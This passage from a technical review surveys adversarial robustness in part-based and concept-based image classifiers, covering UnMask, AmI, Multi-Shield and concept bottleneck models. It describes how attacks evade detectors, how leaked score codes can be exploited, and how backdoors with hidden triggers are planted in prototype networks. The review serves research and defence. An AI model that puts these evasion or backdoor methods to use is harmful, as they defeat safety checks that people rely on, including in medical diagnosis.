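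ROCK relies more on shape and less on texture than ResNet-50 does. Li, Wang and colleagues gave photographs of people the texture of a dog and allowed only the answers "person" and "dog". ResNet-50 chose "person", the answer that matches the shape, for 22.8% of the images and ROCK for 45.9%, so ROCK still followed texture slightly more often than shape.

Like the jointly trained part models, ROCK can work with fewer part labels. In one test, 50 of the 125 PartImageNet categories had hand-drawn parts for only 10 images each. On those categories, ROCK's accuracy at 0.5/255 was 36.2%, compared with 43.2% when all the images had part labels and at most 25.8% for the monolithic networks. In another test, an algorithm divided objects into parts without any human labels, but it produced reasonable parts for only 45 categories, which had to be picked out by hand. On those 45, ROCK's accuracy at 1/255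 was 19.6%, not far below the 22.6% it had with hand-labelled parts, but its clean accuracy was eight points lower. The algorithm's parts had no names, so Li, Wang and colleagues based the rules on which parts touched in at least 90% of the training images.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Both systems had been tried only on small sets of images, because few photographs had part labels. To provide more, Li, Liu and colleagues had people outline parts in 100 photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, reusing earlier labels for 90 categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on this, or roughly five minutes per new image. At that rate, labelling all 1.3 million training images would take more than 110,000 hours, so the researchers used pseudo-labels for the remaining images.

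The team also had to decide what the parts of a thousand different objects are. They consulted Wikidata, a public database, which lists the parts of a hammer as the handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata listed no parts, volunteers named the ones they thought important. Neither method worked for some objects, such as the flatworm, which the team treated as a single part.

The result has more than 3,300 kinds of part, so a two-stage classifier that receives one mask per part needs thousands of inputs. The two-stage model grew to 60.9 million parameters, more than twice the size of ResNet-50. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore gave up the modular structure. Their model, MPM, is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict the parts from its internal features at three levels of detail. The researchers remove these layers after training, which leaves a monolithic network that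 has learned from part labels.

They trained all these models adversarially at 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same size.

| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Two-stage part model | 67.3% | 38.7% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| MPM, outlines of whole objects only | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| MPM, parts predicted at one level only | 67.3% | 36.9% |
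| MPM, hand-drawn part labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% |

Part labels add one point of robust accuracy here and less than one of clean accuracy. The test used 10,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about one point either way. MPM also gained 2.7 points against attacks with an ℓ₂ limit, which it had not trained on (24.3% versus 21.6%), so the small improvement is probably real. The gain in clean accuracy was much larger on Part-ImageNet, at 11 points. One likely reason for the difference is that ImageNet has about 60 times as many training images, which leaves less for the part labels to add.

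The benefit also depends on design details, and several versions were less robust than the network without part labels. Training on the hand-drawn labels alone lowered robustness by five points, perhaps because the network memorised the small share of images that had them.

MPM scores higher than the earlier part models on their own categories. On the 11 broad classes of Part-ImageNet, it reached 91.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy at an attack size of 8/255, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for the downsampled model. Li, Liu and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because MPM was trained on far more data. On ImageNet, MPM's robust accuracy of 39.1% is well below the 62.12% that Amini and colleagues reached at the same attack size without part labels, though they did not use a ResNet-50.

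At this scale, part labels hardly affect the reliance on texture. They raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various artworks from 6.9% to 7.4% without adversarial training and from 12.5% to 12.6% with it. Adversarial training had a much larger effect than part labels. Sitawarin and colleagues found no such effect on their smaller dataset, so the two results conflict on what makes a network rely on shape.

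### Why finer labels might help

There is also a mathematical argument that detailed labels can make a network more robust. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, consider a task with two classes, each made up of several clusters. The classes could be "animal" and "vehicle", with clusters for cats, dogs, cars and lorries. There are k clusters in all, and each input is a cluster's centre plus random noise. The centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length √d, where d is the number of input values.

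They prove that in a simple network trained only on the two class labels, every unit that raises the score for a class, "animal" or "vehicle", ends up responding to the sum of all that class's centres. This is enough to classify almost all unaltered inputs correctly, but it makes the network easy to attack.

Take an input at the centre of the cat cluster. The network's score for it is proportional to d, the squared length of that centre. The attacker adds a little of every vehicle centre and subtracts a little of every animal centre, including those for animals that have nothing to do with cats. All k of these changes push the score the same way. The combined direction has length √(kd), so a change of size δ lowers the score by δ√(kd). The score reaches zero when

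δ = d / √(kd) = √(d/k)

A network that kept the clusters apart would withstand changes of a size proportional to √d. Averaging makes the network about √k times easier to fool, where k is the number of clusters, so with 16 clusters it is about four times easier to fool.

Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that the same kind of training finds the more robust solution if the labels identify each example's cluster. The network learns to tell cats from dogs as well as from cars, so each unit has to respond to a single cluster centre. Adding up the probabilities for the animal clusters and subtracting those for the vehicle clusters gives a two-class answer that resists changes of order √d.

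They tested the idea on real images from CIFAR-10, where the task was to separate the first five classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels kept more accuracy under attack than networks trained only on the two groups. The same was true on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. None of these networks had adversarial training. The attack was ordinary PGD rather than AutoAttack, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

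The results for part labels only loosely fit the theory of Li, Pan and colleagues, who consider the two consistent. In the theory, each input belongs to a single cluster, which is a kind of object, whereas a photograph of a dog shows a head, a body and a tail at once. The theory also predicts more robustness from ordinary training, but the part models without adversarial training scored 0% at 8/255, and with adversarial training the part labels raised clean accuracy instead. ROCK's results at 1/255 fit better, since naming parts instead of whole objects raised accuracy from 14.4% to 19.4%, but at 2/255 the same change lowered it from 2.8% to 1.7%.

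The proofs require strong assumptions. The network has two layers, but only the first is trained, starting from very small random weights. The clusters are equally common, and the two classes contain similar numbers of them. If k is the number of clusters, the number of input values must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, and the number of training examples at least as fast as k⁷. Ignoring constant factors, ten clusters would require ten billion input values. The averaging also appeared in experiments on artificial data with 3,072 input values, so it may occur under weaker assumptions than the proofs require.

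Finer labels don't guarantee a robust network even under these assumptions. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that classifies clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging network, because each of its units responds to one centre plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. Training avoids this solution only because gradient descent from small starting weights leads to the robust one.

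## A part detector that checks the classifier's label

An ordinary monolithic classifier can name the object while a part detector only checks whether the parts in the image fit that name. If they don't, the system rejects the label and either gives no answer or chooses another one.

These checks catch most attacks by people who don't know about them, but there is little evidence that they stop attackers who do. Nobody seems to have published a test of UnMask, the main example, against an informed attacker. A similar check for face recognition failed completely. A recent check that compares images with text adds 1 to 7 percentage points to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers.

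### How UnMask checks a label

Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UNMASK*, describe a system with three components:

- a classifier, which is an ordinary network such as ResNet-50
- a part extractor, which is a separately trained network that looks for parts in the same image
- a class-feature table, which lists the parts that each of 20 kinds of object should have.

The extractor is a Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects in a picture. Freitas and colleagues trained it on parts instead of whole objects, using 180,423 outlines in 9,323 photographs from PASCAL-Part. They merged the dataset's 18 labels for legs, such as the lower right front leg, into one. After this and similar mergers, the extractor recognises 44 features.

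UnMask compares the parts it finds with the parts it expects by calculating their Jaccard similarity:

s = (number of parts on both lists) / (number of parts on either list)

The distance is d = 1 − s. UnMask accepts the classifier's label if d is below a threshold t and rejects it otherwise.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a bicycle so that the classifier labels it a bird. A simplified table lists a wheel, frame, saddle, handlebar and pedal for a bicycle, and a head, beak, wing, leg and tail for a bird. The threshold is 0.8.

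1. The classifier returns "bird".
2. The extractor finds a wheel, a frame and a saddle, but misses the handlebar and pedal.
3. UnMask looks up the parts of a bird. The two lists contain eight different parts and have none in common, so s is 0 and d is 1.
4. Since 1 is above the threshold, UnMask rejects "bird".
5. UnMask then compares the extracted parts with every class in the table. Three of the bicycle's five parts are there, so s is 0.6. A motorbike with a wheel, saddle, handlebar and headlight would score 2/5, or 0.4. UnMask returns "bicycle".

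Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can let more attacks through. If leaves hide all of a real bird except its tail, s is 1/5 and d is 0.8, so UnMask wrongly rejects the label. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this false alarm. But if the extractor also mistakes part of the altered bicycle for a leg, s for "bird" becomes 1/8 and d is 0.875, so UnMask would accept the wrong label at that threshold.

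Unlike the rules in ROCK, the comparison does not cover where the parts are or whether they are connected. A heap of spare bicycle parts would therefore pass as a bicycle, and so would a printed photograph of a bicycle.

### Results against an attacker who doesn't know about the check

Freitas and colleagues explain UnMask with the bicycle example but left bicycles out of their experiments because an error in converting the data had labelled handlebars as hands. They used four sets of three or five other classes and tested on Flickr photographs that each showed a single class.

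The tests assumed a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the extractor or the table. The attacks were PGD and a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Each had two strengths under a per-pixel limit (8/255 and 16/255) and two under an ℓ₂ limit.

The best detection result highlighted in the paper is 96.75% of attacks caught, with false alarms on 9.66% of unaltered images. This was for the classes that share the fewest parts, under the weaker ℓ₂ version of the momentum attack. On the same classes, with DenseNet-121 as the classifier, the area under the detection curve was 0.95 to 0.97 for all eight attack settings. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

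Half the images in the detection test were attacked, which would be very unusual in practice. If an attacker had altered one image in 1,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every attack caught, so a system that stopped at each alarm would be hard to use.

Replacing the label makes false alarms less harmful, because the extractor may choose the correct class anyway. This probably explains why UnMask lowers clean accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points. The table shows how often the whole system returned the correct label with ResNet-50 as the classifier. The two middle columns show results under the momentum attack, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

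| Classes | Parts that classes share | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, with UnMask | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Average of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.89% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 68% | 84% |
| 5 | 23.53% | 97% | 93% | 79% | 63% | 81% |
| 5 | 29.41% | 97% | 91% | 73% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 50.00% | 97% | 92% | 77% | 63% | 80% |

The classifier is wrong on every image in the two middle columns, so all the correct labels there come from the extractor and the table. These columns show how accurately a part-based classifier labels images that the attacker altered to fool a different network. Doubling the size of the change from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers accuracy by 14 to 18 points, so changes aimed at the classifier also disrupt the extractor.

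PGD looks like a weaker test here than the momentum attack. At 8/255, the undefended ResNet-50 kept 17 to 31% accuracy under PGD but no accuracy under the momentum attack. The claim that UnMask corrects up to 93% of images attacked with PGD refers to the weaker ℓ₂ setting.

Freitas and colleagues report that UnMask was 31 points more accurate on average than adversarial training. The test conditions strongly favoured UnMask, because the attacker knew all the parameters of the adversarially trained network but none of the extractor's. The researchers also trained that network on changes of 4/255, the size that worked best against most attacks in their validation tests, and then attacked it with changes two and four times as large.

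### Classes that share parts

The check works only if the wrong label implies different parts from the right one. In the class-feature table, cats and dogs both have ears, eyes, a head, a nose and paws, and dogs also have a muzzle. Suppose the extractor finds these six parts in an image of a dog that the classifier has labelled "cat". Counting only these parts, s is 5/6 and d is 0.17, so the check would accept the wrong label at almost any useful threshold.

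Freitas and colleagues conclude that shared parts limit UnMask more than the number of classes does. The results partly support this. With three classes, raising the share of common parts from 6.89% to 50% lowers the average from 84% to 80%. But under all eight attacks, UnMask did worse with five classes and 29.41% of parts in common than with three classes and 50%, so the number of classes evidently matters too. With more classes, the extractor has more ways to choose the wrong label after UnMask rejects the original.

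The researchers argue that confusing a dog with a cat often doesn't matter but confusing a car with a person does, and that designers can choose classes with few parts in common. Their argument is reasonable for a system that only has to tell vehicles from people, but it wouldn't help one that has to distinguish dog breeds, which have the same parts.

The attacks in these tests also counted as successful if they produced any wrong label. An attacker who knew the table could instead target a class with similar parts, and the average results give little indication of how often that would succeed.

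### The missing adaptive test

Sitawarin and colleagues object that Freitas and colleagues did not test UnMask against an adaptive attacker, a test that many other defences have failed.

The closest thing to a later test is a master's thesis, *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (Xiong, 2021), which reran UnMask on the same four sets of classes and eight attack settings. With DenseNet-121 as the classifier, the system returned the correct label for 80.5% of attacked images. This rose to 87.0% with a ResNet-101 that had extra layers for filtering out noise. Some of the gain may come from the new classifier, which was right 18.3% of the time without UnMask, compared with 6.2% for DenseNet-121. The thesis confirms the earlier results but doesn't resolve the objection, because the attacker again knew nothing about the check.

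Freitas and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have a harder task because they would have to change the label and the parts together. Zhang and colleagues argue much the same for CARE. Hiding every part from the extractor wouldn't be enough, because s would then be 0 for every class and UnMask would reject the label, though it would have no basis for choosing another.

However, UnMask's extractor has no adversarial training, and the segmenters that Sitawarin and colleagues built failed under direct attack without it. The extractor is a different network, but there is no obvious reason it would do much better.

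Some systems try to detect attacks with a related check, which tests whether the objects in a scene belong together. *ADC* (2021) reports that attacks designed with knowledge of such a check fooled the object detector at very high rates and usually passed the check as well.

### A similar check for faces

The closest precedent for UnMask is AmI, which Tao, Ma and colleagues developed for face recognition (*Attacks Meet Interpretability*, 2018). They reasoned that a correct identification should depend on features people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while an adversarial example exploits other patterns. AmI therefore tests whether the identification stays the same when the visible features are given more weight.

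The researchers first looked for the neurons that respond to each facial feature in VGG-Face, a standard face-recognition network. For the nose, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed a lot. They then pasted the original nose into other faces and noted which neurons changed little. They called the neurons that met both conditions "witnesses" for the nose. They needed only ten photographs and found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer.

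AmI then makes a copy of the network with altered activations. If v is the output of a witness neuron, the copy replaces it with

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ))) × v

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the outputs, and β is a setting that Tao and colleagues fixed at 60. The copy also weakens other neurons in the same layer if their outputs are above the witnesses' average. If the original and the copy name different people, AmI reports an attack.

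The copy has the same learned parameters as the classifier it checks, so the two are likely to share weaknesses.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples on average across seven kinds of attack, with a false alarm rate of 9.91%. An earlier method, feature squeezing, detected 55% with a false alarm rate of 23.3%. None of the attacks was designed to evade AmI.

One of the paper's tests suggests that the named features contributed less to detection than the detector's design implies. Leaving out the witness neurons for the nose hardly changed the detection rates but raised the false alarm rate to 27.41%. The choice of neurons seems to have mattered mainly for recognising unaltered faces correctly. Much of the detection may have come simply from disturbing the network, which can be enough to change its answer on an adversarial example.

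Carlini (2019) found in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. Even an attacker who ignored AmI when altering images, but could keep trying, always obtained one that AmI accepted. AmI's detection rate on these images was 0%, lower than its false-alarm rate on unaltered ones. The attacker sought any wrong identity rather than a particular one, and changed each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Tao and colleagues had not published a limit but gave Carlini this one when he asked. He notes that it is a third of the size used in almost all earlier work.

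In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defended AmI, objecting that Carlini had counted only the images that got past the detector. They also found that, with β lowered from 60 to 5, AmI caught every attack of his type that had previously evaded it. They did not report how many false alarms the new setting caused.

Ma and Ye, two of the same researchers, later reported the missing figures in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). AmI performed very badly in their test of 6,705 altered images with β at 5. The classifier still identified 5,385 of the images correctly, and AmI flagged 4,948 of these, or 92%. It also flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the classifier, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize attacks, because it flagged nearly every image.

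When a witness neuron's output is three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by about 1.2 with a β of 60 and by about 1.6 with a β of 5. The larger distortion makes the copy give a different label from the original on most images, whether or not the attack worked.

Ma and Ye also could not reproduce the original detection rates with the published setting. AmI detected 19% or 40% of attacks that add a patch to the image, depending on the target, instead of the reported 97% and 98%. They could match the published figures only by using different values of β, from 8 to 19, for different attacks. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose β to suit it. Detection also varied with the operating system and the software library.

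AmI is still a method for finding neurons related to facial features, but there is no reliable evidence that it detects attacks. Its original headline figures, about 95% detection and 10% false alarms, were almost the same as UnMask's. UnMask has a stronger design because its extractor is a separate network trained on different labels. But AmI shows that such figures can be worthless for predicting how a system performs when someone else attacks it.

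### Comparing an image with text

Some recent checks compare an image with a written description instead of a list of parts. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Shield, which adds such a check to an existing classifier. Multi-Shield uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and a matching description similar internal representations.

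For each class i, Multi-Shield writes a description Pᵢ, such as "Picture of a bicycle". CLIP turns the image and the description into two lists of numbers, and h(x, Pᵢ) measures how closely they point in the same direction. If the classifier has chosen class j, the rejection score is

R = (highest h(x, Pᵢ) over all classes) − h(x, Pⱼ)

Suppose the classifier labels the altered bicycle a bird, and CLIP scores "Picture of a bicycle" at 0.29 and "Picture of a bird" at 0.18. R is then 0.11. Because R is above zero, Multi-Shield gives no answer. It answers only when CLIP's highest-scoring label matches the classifier's, so there is no threshold to adjust.

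Multi-Shield uses CLIP to judge the object as a whole and has no part detectors. Villani and colleagues suggest that richer descriptions could mention features such as feathers and wings, but their tests used only the class names. The method can't work with meaningless class names, such as "Class 1".

The adaptive attacker knows the parameters of both networks and the descriptions, and tries to make both networks give the same wrong label. The attack is a version of AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the usual limit for ImageNet. For each dataset, the table shows an ordinary classifier and the adversarially trained classifiers that gained least and most. For Multi-Shield, robust accuracy counts a refusal as a success.

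| Images | Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with Multi-Shield | Robust, alone | With Multi-Shield, attacker unaware | With Multi-Shield, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | smallest gain | 93.7% | 91.6% | 65.6% | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | largest gain | 85.7% | 84.2% | 52.9% | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet | smallest gain | 74.9% | 67.3% | 26.2% | 87.8% | 30.7% |
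| ImageNet | largest gain | 70.9% | 63.8% | 10.3% | 88.7% | 17.4% |

Multi-Shield seems to solve most of the problem when the attacker doesn't know about it. Against an adaptive attacker, it adds 1.3 to 5.5 points to the adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 to 7.1 points on ImageNet. Deep Neural Rejection, an older rejection method, fell even further on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, from 96.1% to 0%.

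Multi-Shield refuses some unaltered images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. These make up 1.5 to 2.1% of all images on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 to 8.0% on ImageNet. The total refusal rate is higher if it also refuses images that the classifier gets wrong, as it should. On ImageNet, Multi-Shield loses at least as many points on unaltered images as it gains under adaptive attack, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are common or a wrong label is much worse than no label.

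Whether a refusal counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. When the attacker targeted only the CIFAR-10 classifier with the largest gain, Multi-Shield refused 39.5% of the images and labelled 52.7% correctly, compared with 52.9% for the classifier alone. Multi-Shield turned most of the wrong labels into refusals but did not increase the number of correct labels. Refusals are useful if a person can take over, but an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign may be satisfied with one.

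CLIP has 0% robust accuracy when attacked directly. The 20.4% for the ordinary classifier therefore comes from combining two fragile networks, and reflects how hard it is to find one small change that makes both give the same wrong answer. In further tests on four other sets of images, with classifiers that had no adversarial training, the system's robust accuracy was 22 to 74% with two convolutional classifiers and 17 to 39% with a vision transformer, which did worst on every set. The versions of CLIP that Villani and colleagues specify also use a vision transformer to process images, so the two networks may fail together more often because they are built alike.

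Multi-Shield's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack was 69.6%, including refusals. The best monolithic classifier, the 75.28% model from Amini and colleagues, does better at the same attack size and labels every image. Villani and colleagues did not try adding their check to that model. They also did not adversarially train CLIP, which they propose as a next step.

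## Bird species recognised from named attributes

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named attributes of the object in an image, such as a bird's wing colour, and then computes the class label from those estimates alone. Attribute labels describe what the wing looks like, while part labels mark where it is.

The evidence doesn't show that an attacker must forge real features to fool a classifier that identifies birds from named attributes. Small pixel changes can add or remove detected attributes while the bird looks the same, and the attribute scores can carry information beyond what their names describe. Whether the species label is harder to change than a single network's depends on the attack, and the published comparisons are small.

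### From photograph to attributes to species

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design under this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their main test on ordinary photographs used CUB, a set of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. Annotators answered 312 yes-or-no questions about each picture, on features such as beak shape and wing colour.

Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and gave every picture of a species the same attribute labels, using the majority answer for that species. This removes annotators' mistakes, but it also lets a "black wing" detector be right every time by identifying the species, without using the wing at all. KEMLP's octagon detector had a similar problem, but it received only the border of the sign, while an attribute detector receives the whole picture.

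The detectors are also less separate than those in KEMLP, which had 19 networks. Engineers can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing an internal layer to give one output per attribute. All 112 detectors then share the layers before it. A pixel change that disturbs these shared layers can shift many attributes at once, so there is little reason to expect the detectors to fail independently.

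### Three ways to train the same model

Suppose x is an image, a its list of attribute labels and y its species. The detectors d turn the image into attribute scores d(x), and the combiner g turns a list of attributes into a species. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training d and g.

In independent training, the two never meet until training is over:

d minimises the attribute error between d(x) and a

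g minimises the label error between g(a) and y

In sequential training, d learns in the same way, but g learns from the frozen detectors' scores instead of the true attributes:

g minimises the label error between g(d(x)) and y

In joint training, d and g learn together:

d and g minimise [ label error between g(d(x)) and y ] + λ × [ attribute error between d(x) and a ]

The weight λ sets how much the attributes matter, as c did for the parts in the jointly trained part models.

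Suppose the "black wing" detector tends to output 0.7 for wings that are black. An independently trained combiner was trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't correct for this. A sequentially trained combiner can learn to treat 0.7 as a yes. Joint training may change the detector too, moving its output towards whatever best separates the species.

On CUB, Koh and colleagues reported about 76% accuracy with independent or sequential training and about 80% with joint training. A standard network reached 82 to 83%. The independent, sequential and joint versions have the same structure and labels, so the gap of about four points between joint training and the other two comes from the training method alone. Few other comparisons of modular classifiers isolate the effect of training as well.

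Koh and colleagues also tested the robustness of all three versions by placing the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. Each version made fewer mistakes than the standard network, but the backgrounds were not chosen to fool the models.

The evidence on deliberate attacks has more gaps. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that concept bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, resisted attacks better than standard convolutional networks. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked jointly and sequentially trained models but no independently trained ones. Independent training, which separates the modules most strictly, seems to have been tested least.

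### Hidden information in the scores

An attribute score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Leakage occurs when this extra information is about the class but is not described by the attribute's name. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in concept bottleneck models in 2021, according to Sinha and colleagues.

Suppose two species of gull have identical attribute labels. No combiner could tell them apart from the attributes as people understand them. But suppose the "yellow bill" detector usually outputs 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second, perhaps because of some difference in the plumage. Both scores mean that the bill is yellow. If the combiner computes

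score for the first species = 40 × (yellow bill − 0.90)

then the first gull gets a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and the second gets −2, or 0.12. The model now separates the two species by a code hidden in the bill score.

An attacker can use the same code. Lowering the "yellow bill" score from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the predicted species, although the model still reports a yellow bill and every other attribute is unchanged. A person checking the list of attributes would see nothing wrong. The attacker only needs to change a score slightly, which is presumably much easier than making the detector report a bill of another colour.

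Joint training encourages leakage most directly, because the label error can push the detectors towards such codes. Sequential training can't change the detectors, but the combiner can still learn to use any code already in their scores. An independently trained combiner can't learn one, because it trains on zeros and ones that are identical for the two gulls. This is a reason to expect independent training to resist attacks better, but few tests have checked this.

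Engineers could also round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the combiner. That would stop the code in this example from working, but it would block gradients, so a standard attack might fail even if the classifier were still vulnerable. Rounding would help only if attackers found it hard to push scores past 0.5.

### Detectors that may look in the wrong place

The claim about forging features also depends on the wing detector responding to the wing. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues checked this in 2021 with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen output. According to Sinha and colleagues, Margeloiu's group found that the map for a single attribute does not show where that attribute is in the image.

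This is expected, because CUB gives all pictures of a species the same attribute labels, so the head or the background can predict the wing colour as well as the wing does. The saliency maps undermine the assumption that a detector depends on the wing, but they don't prove that it ignores the wing, because saliency maps are unreliable and small changes to an image can alter them.

This gives an attacker more places to interfere. If the wing score depends partly on the background, a patch beside the bird might change the reported wing colour. The attributes also give less protection as a group, because a vote between a beak detector and a wing detector is less reliable if both respond to the same area of sky.

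### Erasing and inventing attributes

Sinha and colleagues tested how easily pixel changes can alter the attributes. Their attack looks for a change δ that

maximises the difference between the attributes of x and x + δ

while keeping the species label the same and every pixel within a limit ε.

The experiments used three types of attack. An erasure attack removes attributes that the model had reported, an introduction attack adds attributes it had not reported, and a confounding attack does both. An attribute counts as present if its score is at least 0.5.

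The researchers drew 500 random images from each dataset and skipped those that the model already mislabelled or whose attributes it got badly wrong. Besides joint and sequential training, they tried a hybrid, which trains only the detectors for the first half of training and then the whole model at a lower learning rate. The table shows the results on CUB. Introduced attributes are given as a percentage of the number originally present, and overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the attribute lists before and after a confounding attack.

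| Training | Attributes erased | Attributes introduced | Overlap after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint, with defence | 32% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.20 means that if the model reported 30 attributes before the attack and 30 afterwards, only 10 would be on both lists. Someone reading the second list would imagine a different bird, even though the one in the picture would look unchanged. An attacker can therefore change the reported attributes without faking any visible features.

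The species label is supposed to stay the same when the attack changes the attributes. The combiner receives only the attribute scores, so if most of the reported attributes change and the label doesn't, the combiner may be using leaked information that the scores carry beyond the yes-or-no list. It would behave the same way if it relied on a few attributes that the attack left alone.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes attributes easier to attack, because the detectors learn accidental links between attributes and labels. The erasure results support this, most clearly on handwritten digits, where the attack erased 67% of attributes after joint training and 44% after sequential training. On knee X-rays, however, the confounding attack moved attribute values more after sequential training (1.06 on average) than after joint training (0.57).

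For X-rays, the model grades the severity of arthritis from ten medical attributes, such as the size of bone spurs. Wrong attributes could do harm even when the overall grade is unchanged, because a doctor who trusted them might treat bone spurs that the patient doesn't have. An erasure counted as successful if it moved an attribute by more than 2, which the researchers consider enough to affect a diagnosis. Erasure succeeded for 62% of attributes after joint training and 54% after sequential training, with the overall grade unchanged.

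Sinha and colleagues also ran an ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the attributes, on the jointly trained models. On CUB it erased only 1% of the targeted attributes. This figure is weak evidence because it is hard to reconcile with the confounding comparison, where the same kind of attack reduced the overlap to 0.51. If the figure is reliable and the attack usually changed the predicted species, it would be strong evidence that attackers can bypass the named attributes.

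### Adversarial training for attributes

The defence in the table, robust concept learning, is adversarial training in which the attack on each training image tries to raise the attribute error instead of the label error. If x̃ is the attacked image, training minimises

γ × label error on x + λ × attribute error on x + α × attribute error on x̃

The defence roughly halves the success of most attacks on CUB. On the knee X-rays, it reduces successful erasures from 62% to 5% with joint training and from 54% to 1% with hybrid training. Sinha and colleagues prefer the hybrid version, but the joint model did better against the introduction attack on CUB, which added 23% new attributes to the hybrid model and 13% to the joint one.

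The label error in this formula uses only unaltered images. The defence therefore trains the detectors to output the same attributes under attack, but doesn't directly train the model to return the right species. A combiner that is sensitive to small differences between scores could remain fragile even when no attribute's score crosses the 0.5 threshold. All the attacks in these tests were designed to preserve the label, so the tests can't show whether the defended models would keep it against an attacker trying to change it.

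### Stored patches instead of named attributes

Prototype networks are a related design that needs no attribute labels. Their prototypes are stored internal representations of small patches from training photographs. For a new image, the network measures how closely each prototype matches some part of the picture, and a final layer computes the label from these similarities. As an explanation, the user is shown which parts of the bird look like which parts of a known bird.

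Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed how little a prototype-based explanation can mean. They replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a recent prototype network trained on CUB, with patches from photographs of cars. For each prototype, they chose the car patch with the most similar internal representation. They then retrained the final layer.

| Base network | Bird prototypes | Cars, used during training | Cars, swapped in afterwards |
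|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

After the swap, accuracy on birds (last column) fell by only 1.5 points with the best base network. One of the altered network's explanations matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The network can evidently give a high score to a match that looks absurd to a person, so a sensible-looking match is weak evidence that the network uses the feature a person has in mind.

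This attacker changes the model rather than the image, and so needs full access to the model. The second attack in the study is a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training so that a small printed pattern, called the trigger, later changes the label. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They placed one of four triggers in a random corner of each image.

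The network was trained to give images with a trigger the opposite label. In the "disguising" version, it was also trained to keep the internal representation of such an image close to that of the clean image, so that the explanation would not highlight the trigger. These backdoors changed 82 to 91% of labels for skin lesions and 75 to 84% for X-rays. In the "red herring" version, the explanation could change and supply false evidence for the new label. These backdoors changed 89 to 97% of labels for skin lesions and 78 to 96% for X-rays. Accuracy on clean images fell by between zero and about six points.

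Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for secure applications. These models have no stored patches that an attacker could swap, and people can compare each named attribute with the picture. If a trigger made a model report an irregular border on a smooth-edged mole, a doctor might notice. But the study did not attack any concept bottleneck models, so it did not test this recommendation.

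Leakage weakens the argument, because someone who controls the training of a concept bottleneck model could try to hide a backdoor in small differences between scores. The trigger would then change the label without changing any reported attribute. The results of Sinha and colleagues also show that a reported attribute can disagree with the picture without any visible sign of tampering. Labels give attributes names that people can check against the picture, which prototypes lack, but the names help only if people check them.

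### Attacks on the attribute layer

How far do the scores have to move before the species changes? Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated this for a model with a linear combiner, which gives each species a weighted sum of the attribute scores. If w_y and w_t are the weights for the current species and the attacker's target, the smallest change that makes the target overtake the current species has the size

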